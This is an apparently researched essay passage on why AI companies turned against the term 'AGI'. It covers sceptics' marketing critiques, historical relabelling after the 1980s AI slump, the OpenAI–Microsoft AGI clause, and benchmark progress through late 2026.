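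Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, thinks companies play down AGI because they are still heading for it. He told Goldman that Altman called the term useless to avoid regulation while OpenAI kept improving its models. In Tegmark's view, it is shrewder for companies to save talk of AGI for private meetings with investors. Gizmodo cites the same remark by Altman but thinks companies play down AGI because they can't get there, so the remark seems to be of little use for deciding between the two explanations.

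### Was "AGI" a marketing term all along?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender think "AGI" was a sales device from the start, so they would not be satisfied if companies went back to using it. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they write that the term evokes awesome power much as "AI" did "before it became overexposed in marketing". On this account, the industry has already replaced "AI" with "AGI" because the older term stopped impressing people, and the successor to "AGI" will eventually lose its effect too.

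The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology expected to solve everything takes priority over any particular problem. Schmidt, for example, has dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people are not set up to coordinate a solution and that AGI is the best hope of one. Earlier enthusiasts for technical fixes at least had to show how their technology would work, but the institute complains that nobody explains how AGI will bring about the promised transformation.

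*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the most developed version of this criticism. It distinguishes ordinary hype, which fades once people find out whether the product works, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point and so can't be checked now. People are unsure what AGI is, what they would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money, and each uncertainty leaves room to reinterpret the promise later. The paper contrasts AGI with insulin, a narrowly defined technology whose makers would have struggled to recover if it hadn't worked. The makers of a vaguely defined technology can survive disappointment through "pivots, rebrands, or reconfigured expectations". If that is right, we would expect a change of name after a letdown like GPT-5.

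The theory explains how companies could get away with changing the name, but some of the history behind it is wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes a 2024 description of AGI as "purely a marketing term, disconnected from the research sphere", but researchers had been using the term for more than a decade before OpenAI adopted it. The AI Now Institute gives a more accurate account elsewhere, in which companies such as OpenAI first used the term as shorthand and only later for marketing.

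Some promises about AGI can be checked. In 2011, Legg estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which Belsunces Gonçalves lists among several contradictory timelines. In December 2025, Legg gave the same odds for what he now calls Minimal AGI, and 2028 is close.

A more serious problem is that the sceptics' two arguments are hard to reconcile. Marcus needs "AGI" to have had a clear meaning, because otherwise nobody can say that companies failed to build it. Hanna and Bender say that it never had one. If they are right, companies never made a definite promise, so they have no definite failure to hide. A sceptic who holds both views has to find some part of the promise that everybody understood despite the vagueness. The predicted dates are the best candidate. Altman said in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025, and Musk said 2025 or 2026. No AI met Marcus's standard by the end of 2025, but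 both men had said only that AGI might arrive.

Whether a new name repeats the fault of "AGI" depends on the criteria that come with it. Companies will use any attractive name for marketing, including Amodei's "powerful AI", but outsiders can still check his claims against the capabilities he listed.

### Names that assume what they should prove

The complaint that AI researchers fool people with words is fifty years old. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) wrote that the field had always been "on the border of respectability", and he blamed part of its trouble on what he called wishful mnemonics. A mnemonic here is a name that reminds a programmer what a piece of a program is for. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a passage in which McDermott imagines a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The researcher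 has assumed what still needs to be shown, and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott's remedy was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anybody still believed that it understood something.

One of his examples shows how much a name can contribute. A program that stores the statement IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) seems to know a small fact about happiness. If the second item is renamed, the statement becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he says "looks much more dubious", although the program works exactly as it did before. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, quotes this remark and goes on to replace every name in the program, after which a reader could not tell whether it was about happiness or hamburgers.

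The same test works on the replacements for AGI. If Amodei had called his goal G0034, readers would still have six properties to look for. But if Zuckerberg had used that label instead of "superintelligence", few readers would guess the original term from his letter, which talks about smart glasses and being a better friend.

McDermott was writing about programs that already existed, though, and AGI was the name of a goal. People can reasonably name a goal before they reach it, but the name becomes misleading when a company gives it to a product, or to a team that ships products. McDermott's essay also counts against the idea that renaming is suspicious in itself, since he recommended it as the cure for overclaiming, though it works only if the new name claims less than the old one.

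Mitchell extends his complaint to the names of tests. When machines outscored people on a benchmark called General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines said they understood language better than humans, but the benchmark tested only a very limited version of that ability. The name of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles can mislead people in the same way, because a system that solves them all can sound as if it had achieved AGI.

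### What researchers did after the last bust

AI researchers have dropped a name after a disappointment before, and McDermott described the possibility in advance. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel discussion in which he sketched a worst case for the following five years, though he did not think it likely. A large American military programme would collapse when its autonomous vehicles failed to work, Japan's government would abandon its own project, every start-up would fail, and money for AI would vanish. He added, "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else."

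Much of it came true. Businesses that had bought rule-based expert systems found them expensive to maintain and unreliable in cases the rules didn't cover. Funding largely stopped in the late 1980s. Mitchell recalls that when she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. Senator (2026) says in *Implications for AI Research* that during such slumps, researchers avoid "AI" in funding proposals and use substitutes such as "machine intelligence", "automated cognition" or "decision support". *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that some groups inside companies continued under other names, and that the idea behind expert systems returned in the 1990s as "business logic".

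Many histories also describe an earlier AI winter in the 1970s, after a damning 1973 report to the British government. Another history column in Communications of the ACM disputes this, arguing that AI research grew steadily during the 1970s. The specific examples of relabelling come from the later slump, so the precedent is a single episode.

Senator counted paper titles from that episode and found that "expert systems" disappeared from those at the main American AI research conference after 1989. At a sister conference, which accepted only systems that organisations were using, "expert" appeared in six of 30 titles in 1989 and four of 18 in 1996, roughly a fifth both times. Researchers seem to have given up the label while people with working products went on using it, though the numbers are small and vary from year to year. A similar count for "AGI" would be better evidence of a retreat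 than a collection of interviews, but nobody seems to have made one.

That episode resembles the present. People had promised too much under a name, the name became embarrassing, and some of them chose another while continuing similar work. But in the 1980s funding fell before the names changed, whereas today's leaders began to criticise "AGI" while investment was still rising. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985, and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024.

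The substitutes also differed in ambition. "Decision support" and "business logic" are modest names that describe roughly what the software does, and researchers who used them were promising less in the hope of being believed. A company that replaces "AGI" with "superintelligence" is promising more. That is an odd choice if it wants to lower expectations, but it makes sense if it wants to delay being judged on its promise.

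The history of neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, is the most useful evidence for judging the strong version of this suspicion. Communications of the ACM notes that until recently their supporters were more likely to call the work machine learning than AI, and Mitchell remembers machine-learning researchers as quick to distinguish themselves from a discredited field. Their methods steadily improved while they avoided the label. Rule-based software also survived, as an ordinary feature of databases. Avoidance of "AI" in the 1990s reflected the word's reputation but was a poor guide to the technology's prospects.

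### Do labels change what people believe?

A new name can hide something only if it affects what people think. At the 1984 panel, the AI researcher Roger Schank told a story about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems. The developer, who had a doctorate in biology, believed that such a system contained everything an expert knew. When Schank told him that nobody could do that yet, the developer answered, "No, but that's what expert systems are."

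*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on the effect of labels. In the first, 397 people, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms without a description and rated what they took it to mean. Those who saw "artificial intelligence" imagined something more capable than people who saw "algorithm", "machine learning" or "decision support system". They were also more willing than most other groups to credit it with human traits such as intentions. The choice of term accounted for 18% of the variation in ratings of competence.

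The same people then rated, on a scale from one to five, whether the thing described would do better or worse than a human at each of 13 tasks. The label made no significant difference to these ratings. The largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 points, while the gap between the tasks people thought most and least suitable for a machine, predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness, was about 1.8 points. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with humans led people to treat all ten terms as "not a human".

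In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. Either a human manager or a system with one of six names told him which machine part to check in a factory or rated his calls in a customer service centre. People who read "artificial intelligence" trusted the decision less than people who read "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". But "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any system for judging Chris's calls and the worst for assigning him work. Answers to a longer questionnaire about the justice of the procedure showed no effect of the name.

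In a later survey, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), 954 people read either humanlike or neutral descriptions of two invented AI systems and chose which one they would trust. The type of product seemed to influence their trust more than the style of description did. To explain their choices, people mentioned how much was at stake or said that they had picked the lesser of two evils.

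These results support the sceptics up to a point. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* claims that branding language models as AI "primes customers to believe they have capabilities they lack". The ratings of competence fit that claim, but the ratings of particular tasks do not. Labels seem to affect people's general impression of a system, but much less so when people are asked about a specific task. A new name might therefore make a promise as general as "human-level AI" less clear, but it would do little to confuse someone asking whether a machine can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. An impressive name also has a drawback for a company, because people thought "artificial intelligence" was more competent than an algorithm but trusted it less.

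None of these experiments used the term "AGI" or any of its replacements, and the participants were ordinary adults, who may react differently from investors. Researchers could run an inexpensive, direct test by showing two groups a company's 2023 promise of AGI, followed by a 2026 announcement that says "AGI" for one group and "superintelligence" for the other but is otherwise identical. They could then ask both groups whether the company has kept its promise. If the two groups gave the same answers, the weak version would be much less convincing.

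### How much does the timing prove?

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not necessarily follow. The timing is evidence of a motive, but that evidence is weaker the more likely companies were to change their language without a failure.

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is hiding a failure. Suppose too that a company hiding a failure would drop the term "AGI" 80% of the time, and that a company with nothing to hide would drop it 50% of the time. If the company drops the term, the probability that it is hiding a failure rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. If companies with nothing to hide would drop the term only 10% of the time, the probability rises to 89%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement, which is about how often companies with nothing to hide would drop the term.

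There are good reasons to think that honest companies would also be fairly likely to drop the term. Helen Toner argues that "AGI" became less useful because AI improved, which would make successful companies tire of it too. Six months before GPT-5 appeared, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who had no missed target of their own to explain, wanted researchers to give up AGI as a goal. Amodei avoided the term in 2024, when expectations were still rising. The timing is therefore some evidence for the sceptics' view, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than Gizmodo's.

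A speaker's motive also doesn't affect whether the speaker is right. Altman had an obvious interest in calling the term unhelpful in August 2025, but his reason was that people define it in different ways, and they do, as anyone can check. His interest does affect how much credit he deserves for saying so. If the term was too vague to measure OpenAI's progress in August, it was also too vague to announce that progress in January, when the definitions already conflicted and he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

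## Did contracts and money drive the change of words?

Another explanation for the change of language is that using the term "AGI" could now cost companies money. From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Just over four months after the two companies dropped that condition, OpenAI's president said he thought AGI had arrived. The contract probably discouraged OpenAI from formally declaring AGI, but it explains little about why leaders across the industry turned against the term.

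### What Microsoft stood to lose

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling its technology. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to earn it by building a product, which it said would mean "changing our focus". Instead, it offered to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", according to the announcement quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The restriction to pre-AGI technologies became known as the AGI clause. OpenAI's website said that AGI was "explicitly carved out of all commercial and IP [intellectual property] licensing agreements", and OpenAI's nonprofit board had the authority to decide when the company had reached AGI, as enlightenedspectator recounts.

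The clause suited OpenAI's mission of building AGI for everyone's benefit, because it stopped an investor from owning the rights to sell a machine that could do most people's jobs. In 2023, the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI eventually paying its investors their capped return, the most they were entitled to, saying "bye", and going back to running the company for humanity.

The original contract is not public, so it is unclear how much Microsoft would have lost. Willison describes all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as ending with AGI, as does Field (2026) in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*. OpenAI's public wording is narrower and could mean that Microsoft would keep the older models but get no licence to the AGI itself. Even then, Microsoft would have invested at least $13 billion and lost access to OpenAI's best system when it was most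 valuable.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI, while Microsoft stood to gain from delay. This complicates the idea that the clause made OpenAI avoid the word. OpenAI still had a reason for caution, because declaring AGI would have started a fight with Microsoft. It relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and in October 2025 it needed Microsoft's approval to restructure itself as a for-profit company.

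### From a profit figure to an expert panel

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is too vague to settle a dispute worth billions of dollars. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a more exact definition, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under an undisclosed agreement from 2023, OpenAI would have AGI only once it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

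The figure makes more sense as a contract term than as a definition of intelligence. It let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors everything they were due, whereas the charter's definition might have let the board end the licence much sooner. But a system that did most office work, and that OpenAI sold at cost, could meet the charter's definition and fail the contract's, while a mediocre chatbot with a hugely profitable advertising business could meet only the contract's.

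The AI Now Institute calls the logic of the agreement "straightforwardly commercial". Gizmodo quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as doubting that AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract" would arrive "anytime soon". If the profit test still applied in late 2025, he was forecasting OpenAI's profits at least as much as the abilities of its machines.

The companies revised the deal on 28 October 2025. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified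 AGI.

A declaration of AGI had therefore become less risky for Microsoft and harder for OpenAI to make. Microsoft could still lose its exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research, but not the models. OpenAI's announcement does not name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply. On 27 February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, "remains the same". They still did not publish the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel would judge intelligence or profits.

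Two months later, on 27 April, the companies removed AGI from the deal. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. Field agrees and adds that OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI.

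| Terms | How the parties would establish AGI | What Microsoft would then lose |
|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | OpenAI's nonprofit board decides | Rights to the AGI, and perhaps to all of OpenAI's technology |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | The same |
| October 2025, reaffirmed February 2026 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusive rights, its share of revenue and research rights, but not models or products |
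| April 2026 | No procedure | Nothing |

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for reporters, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces these quotations from a report in The New Stack, a technology publication.

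Brockman left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, but added, "I think we're there," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also presents this as his personal belief.

News reports differed on whether OpenAI shared its president's opinion. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, writes that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI. But Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, writes that the company said the model likely marked the onset of AGI. A year earlier, the difference between the president's opinion and a declaration by the company could have affected Microsoft's rights, but by September it had no effect on them.

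The reports also gave different accounts of what OpenAI means by AGI. Franzen used the charter's definition, and The Next Web used the company's looser one. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that could do all economically valuable work at least as well as humans. That is a much higher standard than the charter's, which covers only "most" such work.

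Brockman explained his view at more length in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. The interviewer brought up the removal of AGI from the Microsoft agreement, but Brockman did not respond to that point.

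Sam Altman sounded quite different a few days before the launch, when he told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and that he would call it "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hermes, 2026, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*). Siegler argues that Brockman was treating it as a marketing term and using it to sell a new model.

### Did the contract hold the word back?

Brockman's remarks fit the theory that legal stakes had discouraged OpenAI from saying AGI had arrived. While the clause was in force, such a statement from the company's president could have started a dispute with Microsoft. Once the clause was gone, he could speak freely. His reply about the contractual trigger shows he had the contract in mind. However, he was answering a question about a formal declaration, and he did not say the clause had ever kept him quiet.

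But OpenAI also had a much better model by then. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said at the briefing that the improvement from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to Astra was larger than the one before it. Franzen reports that in a test of operating ordinary software, Astra scored about seven percentage points higher than Sol and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. The dates don't show whether Brockman said that AGI had arrived because he was now free to, because Astra's performance convinced him, or for both reasons.

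An earlier remark gives some support to the second. Techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI models were already smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world". The item is undated but seems to have been published after the clause was removed. If so, Brockman was free to announce AGI and still thought something was missing. He most praised Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does, with a screen, keyboard and mouse, which he called "almost this universal connector" in the Stratechery interview. That is close to the connection he had said was missing. He was also promoting the product, so his account of its importance is not neutral.

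Altman's statements fit the contract theory poorly. In January 2025, while the clause was in full force, he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. After the October 2025 revision, and apparently before the clause disappeared, he suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", as Windows Central reports. He called the word irrelevant once it no longer affected Microsoft's legal rights. If the contract had been his main reason for playing down AGI, he should have become more willing to use the term after April 2026. The clause may have discouraged a formal declaration of AGI, but it evidently did not stop him from talking about it.

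Some commentators think the contract also explains OpenAI's growing preference for "superintelligence". *Narrative power in the AI era*, by the investment firm Foundation Capital, argues that the new goal avoided the "AGI tripwires" in the Microsoft deal. In an earlier essay, Siegler connects the word with the tension between Altman and Nadella. Both infer a motive from the timing, but naming AGI as a goal never triggered the clause, since OpenAI had done so in its charter before it signed the agreement. Only the arrival of AGI would have triggered it, and announcing that superintelligence had arrived would have implied that AGI had too.

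The contract explains even less about other companies. Anthropic, Google and Meta have no known clause of this kind, yet Dario Amodei and Jeff Dean avoided the term AGI in the same period, and Mark Zuckerberg's letter on superintelligence left it out. Something else must have influenced them, and it may have influenced Altman too.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had a clearer effect on its work than on its choice of name. The October 2025 terms allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, so they did not force it to use another word when Mustafa Suleyman announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence" nine days later. The terms did limit the computing power behind any AGI that Microsoft developed with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared, which might have been a small reason to avoid the label. But the limits were far above the size of the systems used to train leading models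 at the time, and a lawyer would presumably look at what Microsoft built rather than what it called the team.

A message from OpenAI's lawyers telling staff not to say that the company had reached AGI would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Fear, regulation and rivalry

Companies may also have wanted a less frightening word. Hayden Field argued this in a December 2025 article, which Digitpatrox reposted as *Even the AI companies are tired of talking about AGI*. She writes that AI leaders warned for years that their technology could destroy everything, and that these warnings at first seemed to attract investors. The public then soured on the idea, with hunger strikes and a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Field concludes that "less-loaded terminology" is easier to market.

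The protests and the gentler marketing are documented. Microsoft launched its humanist superintelligence project with a website that used soft colours, pictures of nature and the phrase "Approachable Intelligence". Field's inference that public fear led Microsoft to choose the name is reasonable, but it fits Anthropic less well, because "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is not a soothing phrase. "Superintelligence" is not a calming name either, since it suggests something more powerful than AGI.

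Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It describes the leading companies' message in April 2026 as "Get on the AI train or get left behind", and suggests that they were not focusing on public hostility at all. A company can soften one product name and still frighten people in its other announcements, but a company carefully trying to reassure the public would not send this message.

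There is less evidence that companies changed their wording to avoid regulation. Doocs' *The Great AGI Rebranding* (2026), an anonymous commentary, claims that declaring an intention to build AGI is "basically a regulatory invitation". It mentions European legislation and hearings in the US Congress, but it cites no rule that depends on the word and no company that changed its language because of one. It is also careless about who said what, since it lists Anthropic among companies that claimed to be close to AGI and later says that Anthropic barely used the term. Max Tegmark's similar suspicion about Altman is also an inference.

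The rules that applied to Astra did not depend on whether OpenAI called it AGI. The Next Web explains that in the United States, developers could voluntarily give government agencies access to a model before its release, and the director of the National Security Agency used classified tests to decide which models the arrangement covered. In the European Union, the Commission could evaluate a model if its documentation was insufficient or a scientific panel raised an alert. OpenAI had announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. That announcement gave regulators a much more specific reason to look at Astra than the word "AGI" would have. Companies might still worry that the word would lead politicians to pass stricter laws, but nobody has produced evidence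 that this affected their choice of words.

The wish to stand apart from rivals is better documented. In his letter, Zuckerberg calls Meta's vision "distinct from others in the industry" and uses the new name to make the contrast. We can still only infer that he chose the name for this reason rather than to avoid an old promise. Amazon's "useful general intelligence" sounds more practical than its rivals' goals, though the company does not seem to have explained the choice. Rivalry poorly explains why Altman and Dean criticised "AGI", since they offered no brand of their own in its place.

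Companies also have commercial reasons to keep using the word. Fortune (2026) reported in March that some computer scientists think technology companies like "AGI" because its vagueness makes it easy to create excitement by claiming progress towards it. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced the arrival of AGI three days after Astra's release, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Huang gains if customers believe a new era has begun and buy chips for it, and Nvidia, unlike OpenAI, had no AGI clause to worry about. Altman, who had a new model to sell, called the word irrelevant that same week.

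## Had AI stopped improving, or had AGI already arrived?

AI improved quickly while company leaders were turning against the term "AGI", so they were not renaming it because progress had stalled. It is harder to dismiss the weaker suspicion that they were renaming a goal they had not reached, since the best systems of late 2026 still seem to lack some abilities that almost every adult has. Others think AGI has already arrived, and that we fail to notice only because we keep raising the standard.

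### Scores before and after the change of words

Most of the leaders' complaints about "AGI" date from January 2025 to January 2026. If a stall had prompted them, test scores should have levelled off during that year or soon afterwards.

ARC-AGI-2, Chollet's second set of puzzles, covers the whole period. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one, and the only knowledge required is the kind children have by about age four. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025). By the end of that year Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). It reached 54% when an outside team, Poetiq, added software that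 made it check and revise its answers, which raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

The rise from 3% to 31% is the most relevant part because GPT-5's disappointing launch came in the middle of it. People who concluded in August 2025 that AI had stalled were judging one product against the breakthrough they had been led to expect.

Humanity's Last Exam tests reasoning with very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model got 8% of the full set right. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. Fable had an advantage in that comparison because it could use software tools. But GPT-6 Astra could use them too, and it scored only 57.2% in September, according to the AGI Society.

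ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models on unfamiliar games that come without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), and elsewhere gives Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%. The surrounding software explains some of the difference between 70.3% and 100%, but both scores are far above 1%, so progress on this test had not stalled.

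FrontierMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had predicted that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

| Date | Change of language | Results from about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Altman calls AGI a "very sloppy term" | 8% on Humanity's Last Exam |
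| July and August 2025 | Zuckerberg offers "personal superintelligence"; Altman says AGI is "not a super useful term" | ARC-AGI-2 scores rise from 3% in May to 31% by the end of the year |
| January 2026 | Daniela Amodei says the idea of AGI may be outdated | Under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch two months later |
| August and September 2026 | Altman calls AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" | 94% on FrontierMath; 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup |

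In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd also compared 18 months of other people's forecasts with what happened. The public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as sceptics can fairly point out, but anyone who dismissed their promises as hype probably made a bigger mistake.

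This evidence has two gaps. First, scores can't show whether a company leader wrongly feared a stall in 2025 and chose softer words because of it. Second, all these tests have answers that can be marked right or wrong. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues argued that AI could reliably automate a task if the training data covered the necessary knowledge and the results could be checked. Progress may have been much slower in work that meets neither condition, such as deciding which of two business plans is wiser, and these tests would not detect that slowness.

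### From a failed attempt to a proof in three months

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It predicts where the zeta function equals zero, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when an employee asked it to, but had made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros are where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* pointed out that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

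Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) explains that dozens of people had compiled the code, several independently written programs had accepted the proof, and two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

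The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is very strong evidence against a stall, but weaker evidence of general ability. A proof is close to an ideal task for AI by the two conditions that Chollet and colleagues set out. Software can check it, and one number theorist thought this argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). An expert also guided the work for months, though Alpöge gave Claude much of the credit, writing that it "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

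Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof, and the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person who had proved the hypothesis could normally give a lecture on the main idea.

### Ten abilities, and the one that scored zero

*A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, contains the best-known attempt to measure what AI still lacks. Its battery of tests covers ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. The battery's structure comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together.

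| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
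| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of somebody you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer questions without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

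The total more than doubled in about two and a half years, which is more evidence against a stall. But GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so AI could make historic discoveries in the subject with little change to its total. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis gets no more points for it than one that can do school calculus. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, ten were for storing memories, seven for speed, and six each for working memory, retrieval and vision.

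The score for memory storage is zero because training sets the numbers inside a model and ordinary use does not change them. During a conversation the model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but it retains nothing once the conversation ends. Developers work around this by giving the model very long contexts, or by saving notes and searching them later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one ability to cover for a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and will not be enough for tasks that build up information over days or weeks.

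That last point may be too pessimistic. The Riemann proof took months, and if Alpöge's version of Claude also forgets everything between sessions, stored files and an expert collaborator were enough to make up for it. But mathematics is a favourable case because Lean code records exactly what has been proved so far. A new office employee learns mostly from things nobody writes down, such as which customer needs careful handling.

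People grade the battery by hand, so two graders can give the same model different totals. Its examples are in English, and its equal weights are a choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* criticises the averaging, which also strongly affects the totals. If we multiplied the ten scores together and took the tenth root, instead of adding them, the zero for memory would reduce GPT-5's total to zero. GPT-4's total would also be zero, so the totals would not show the two years of progress between the models.

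GPT-5's score is also more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better on some parts of the test. For example, GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback on each attempt. ARC-AGI-3 requires much the same thing, and models are now good at it. Memory shows less sign of change. In September 2026, Musser still counted learning among the weaknesses of current systems. The adapter that helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 preserved its reasoning during a game, which is different from remembering the game a week later.

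### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

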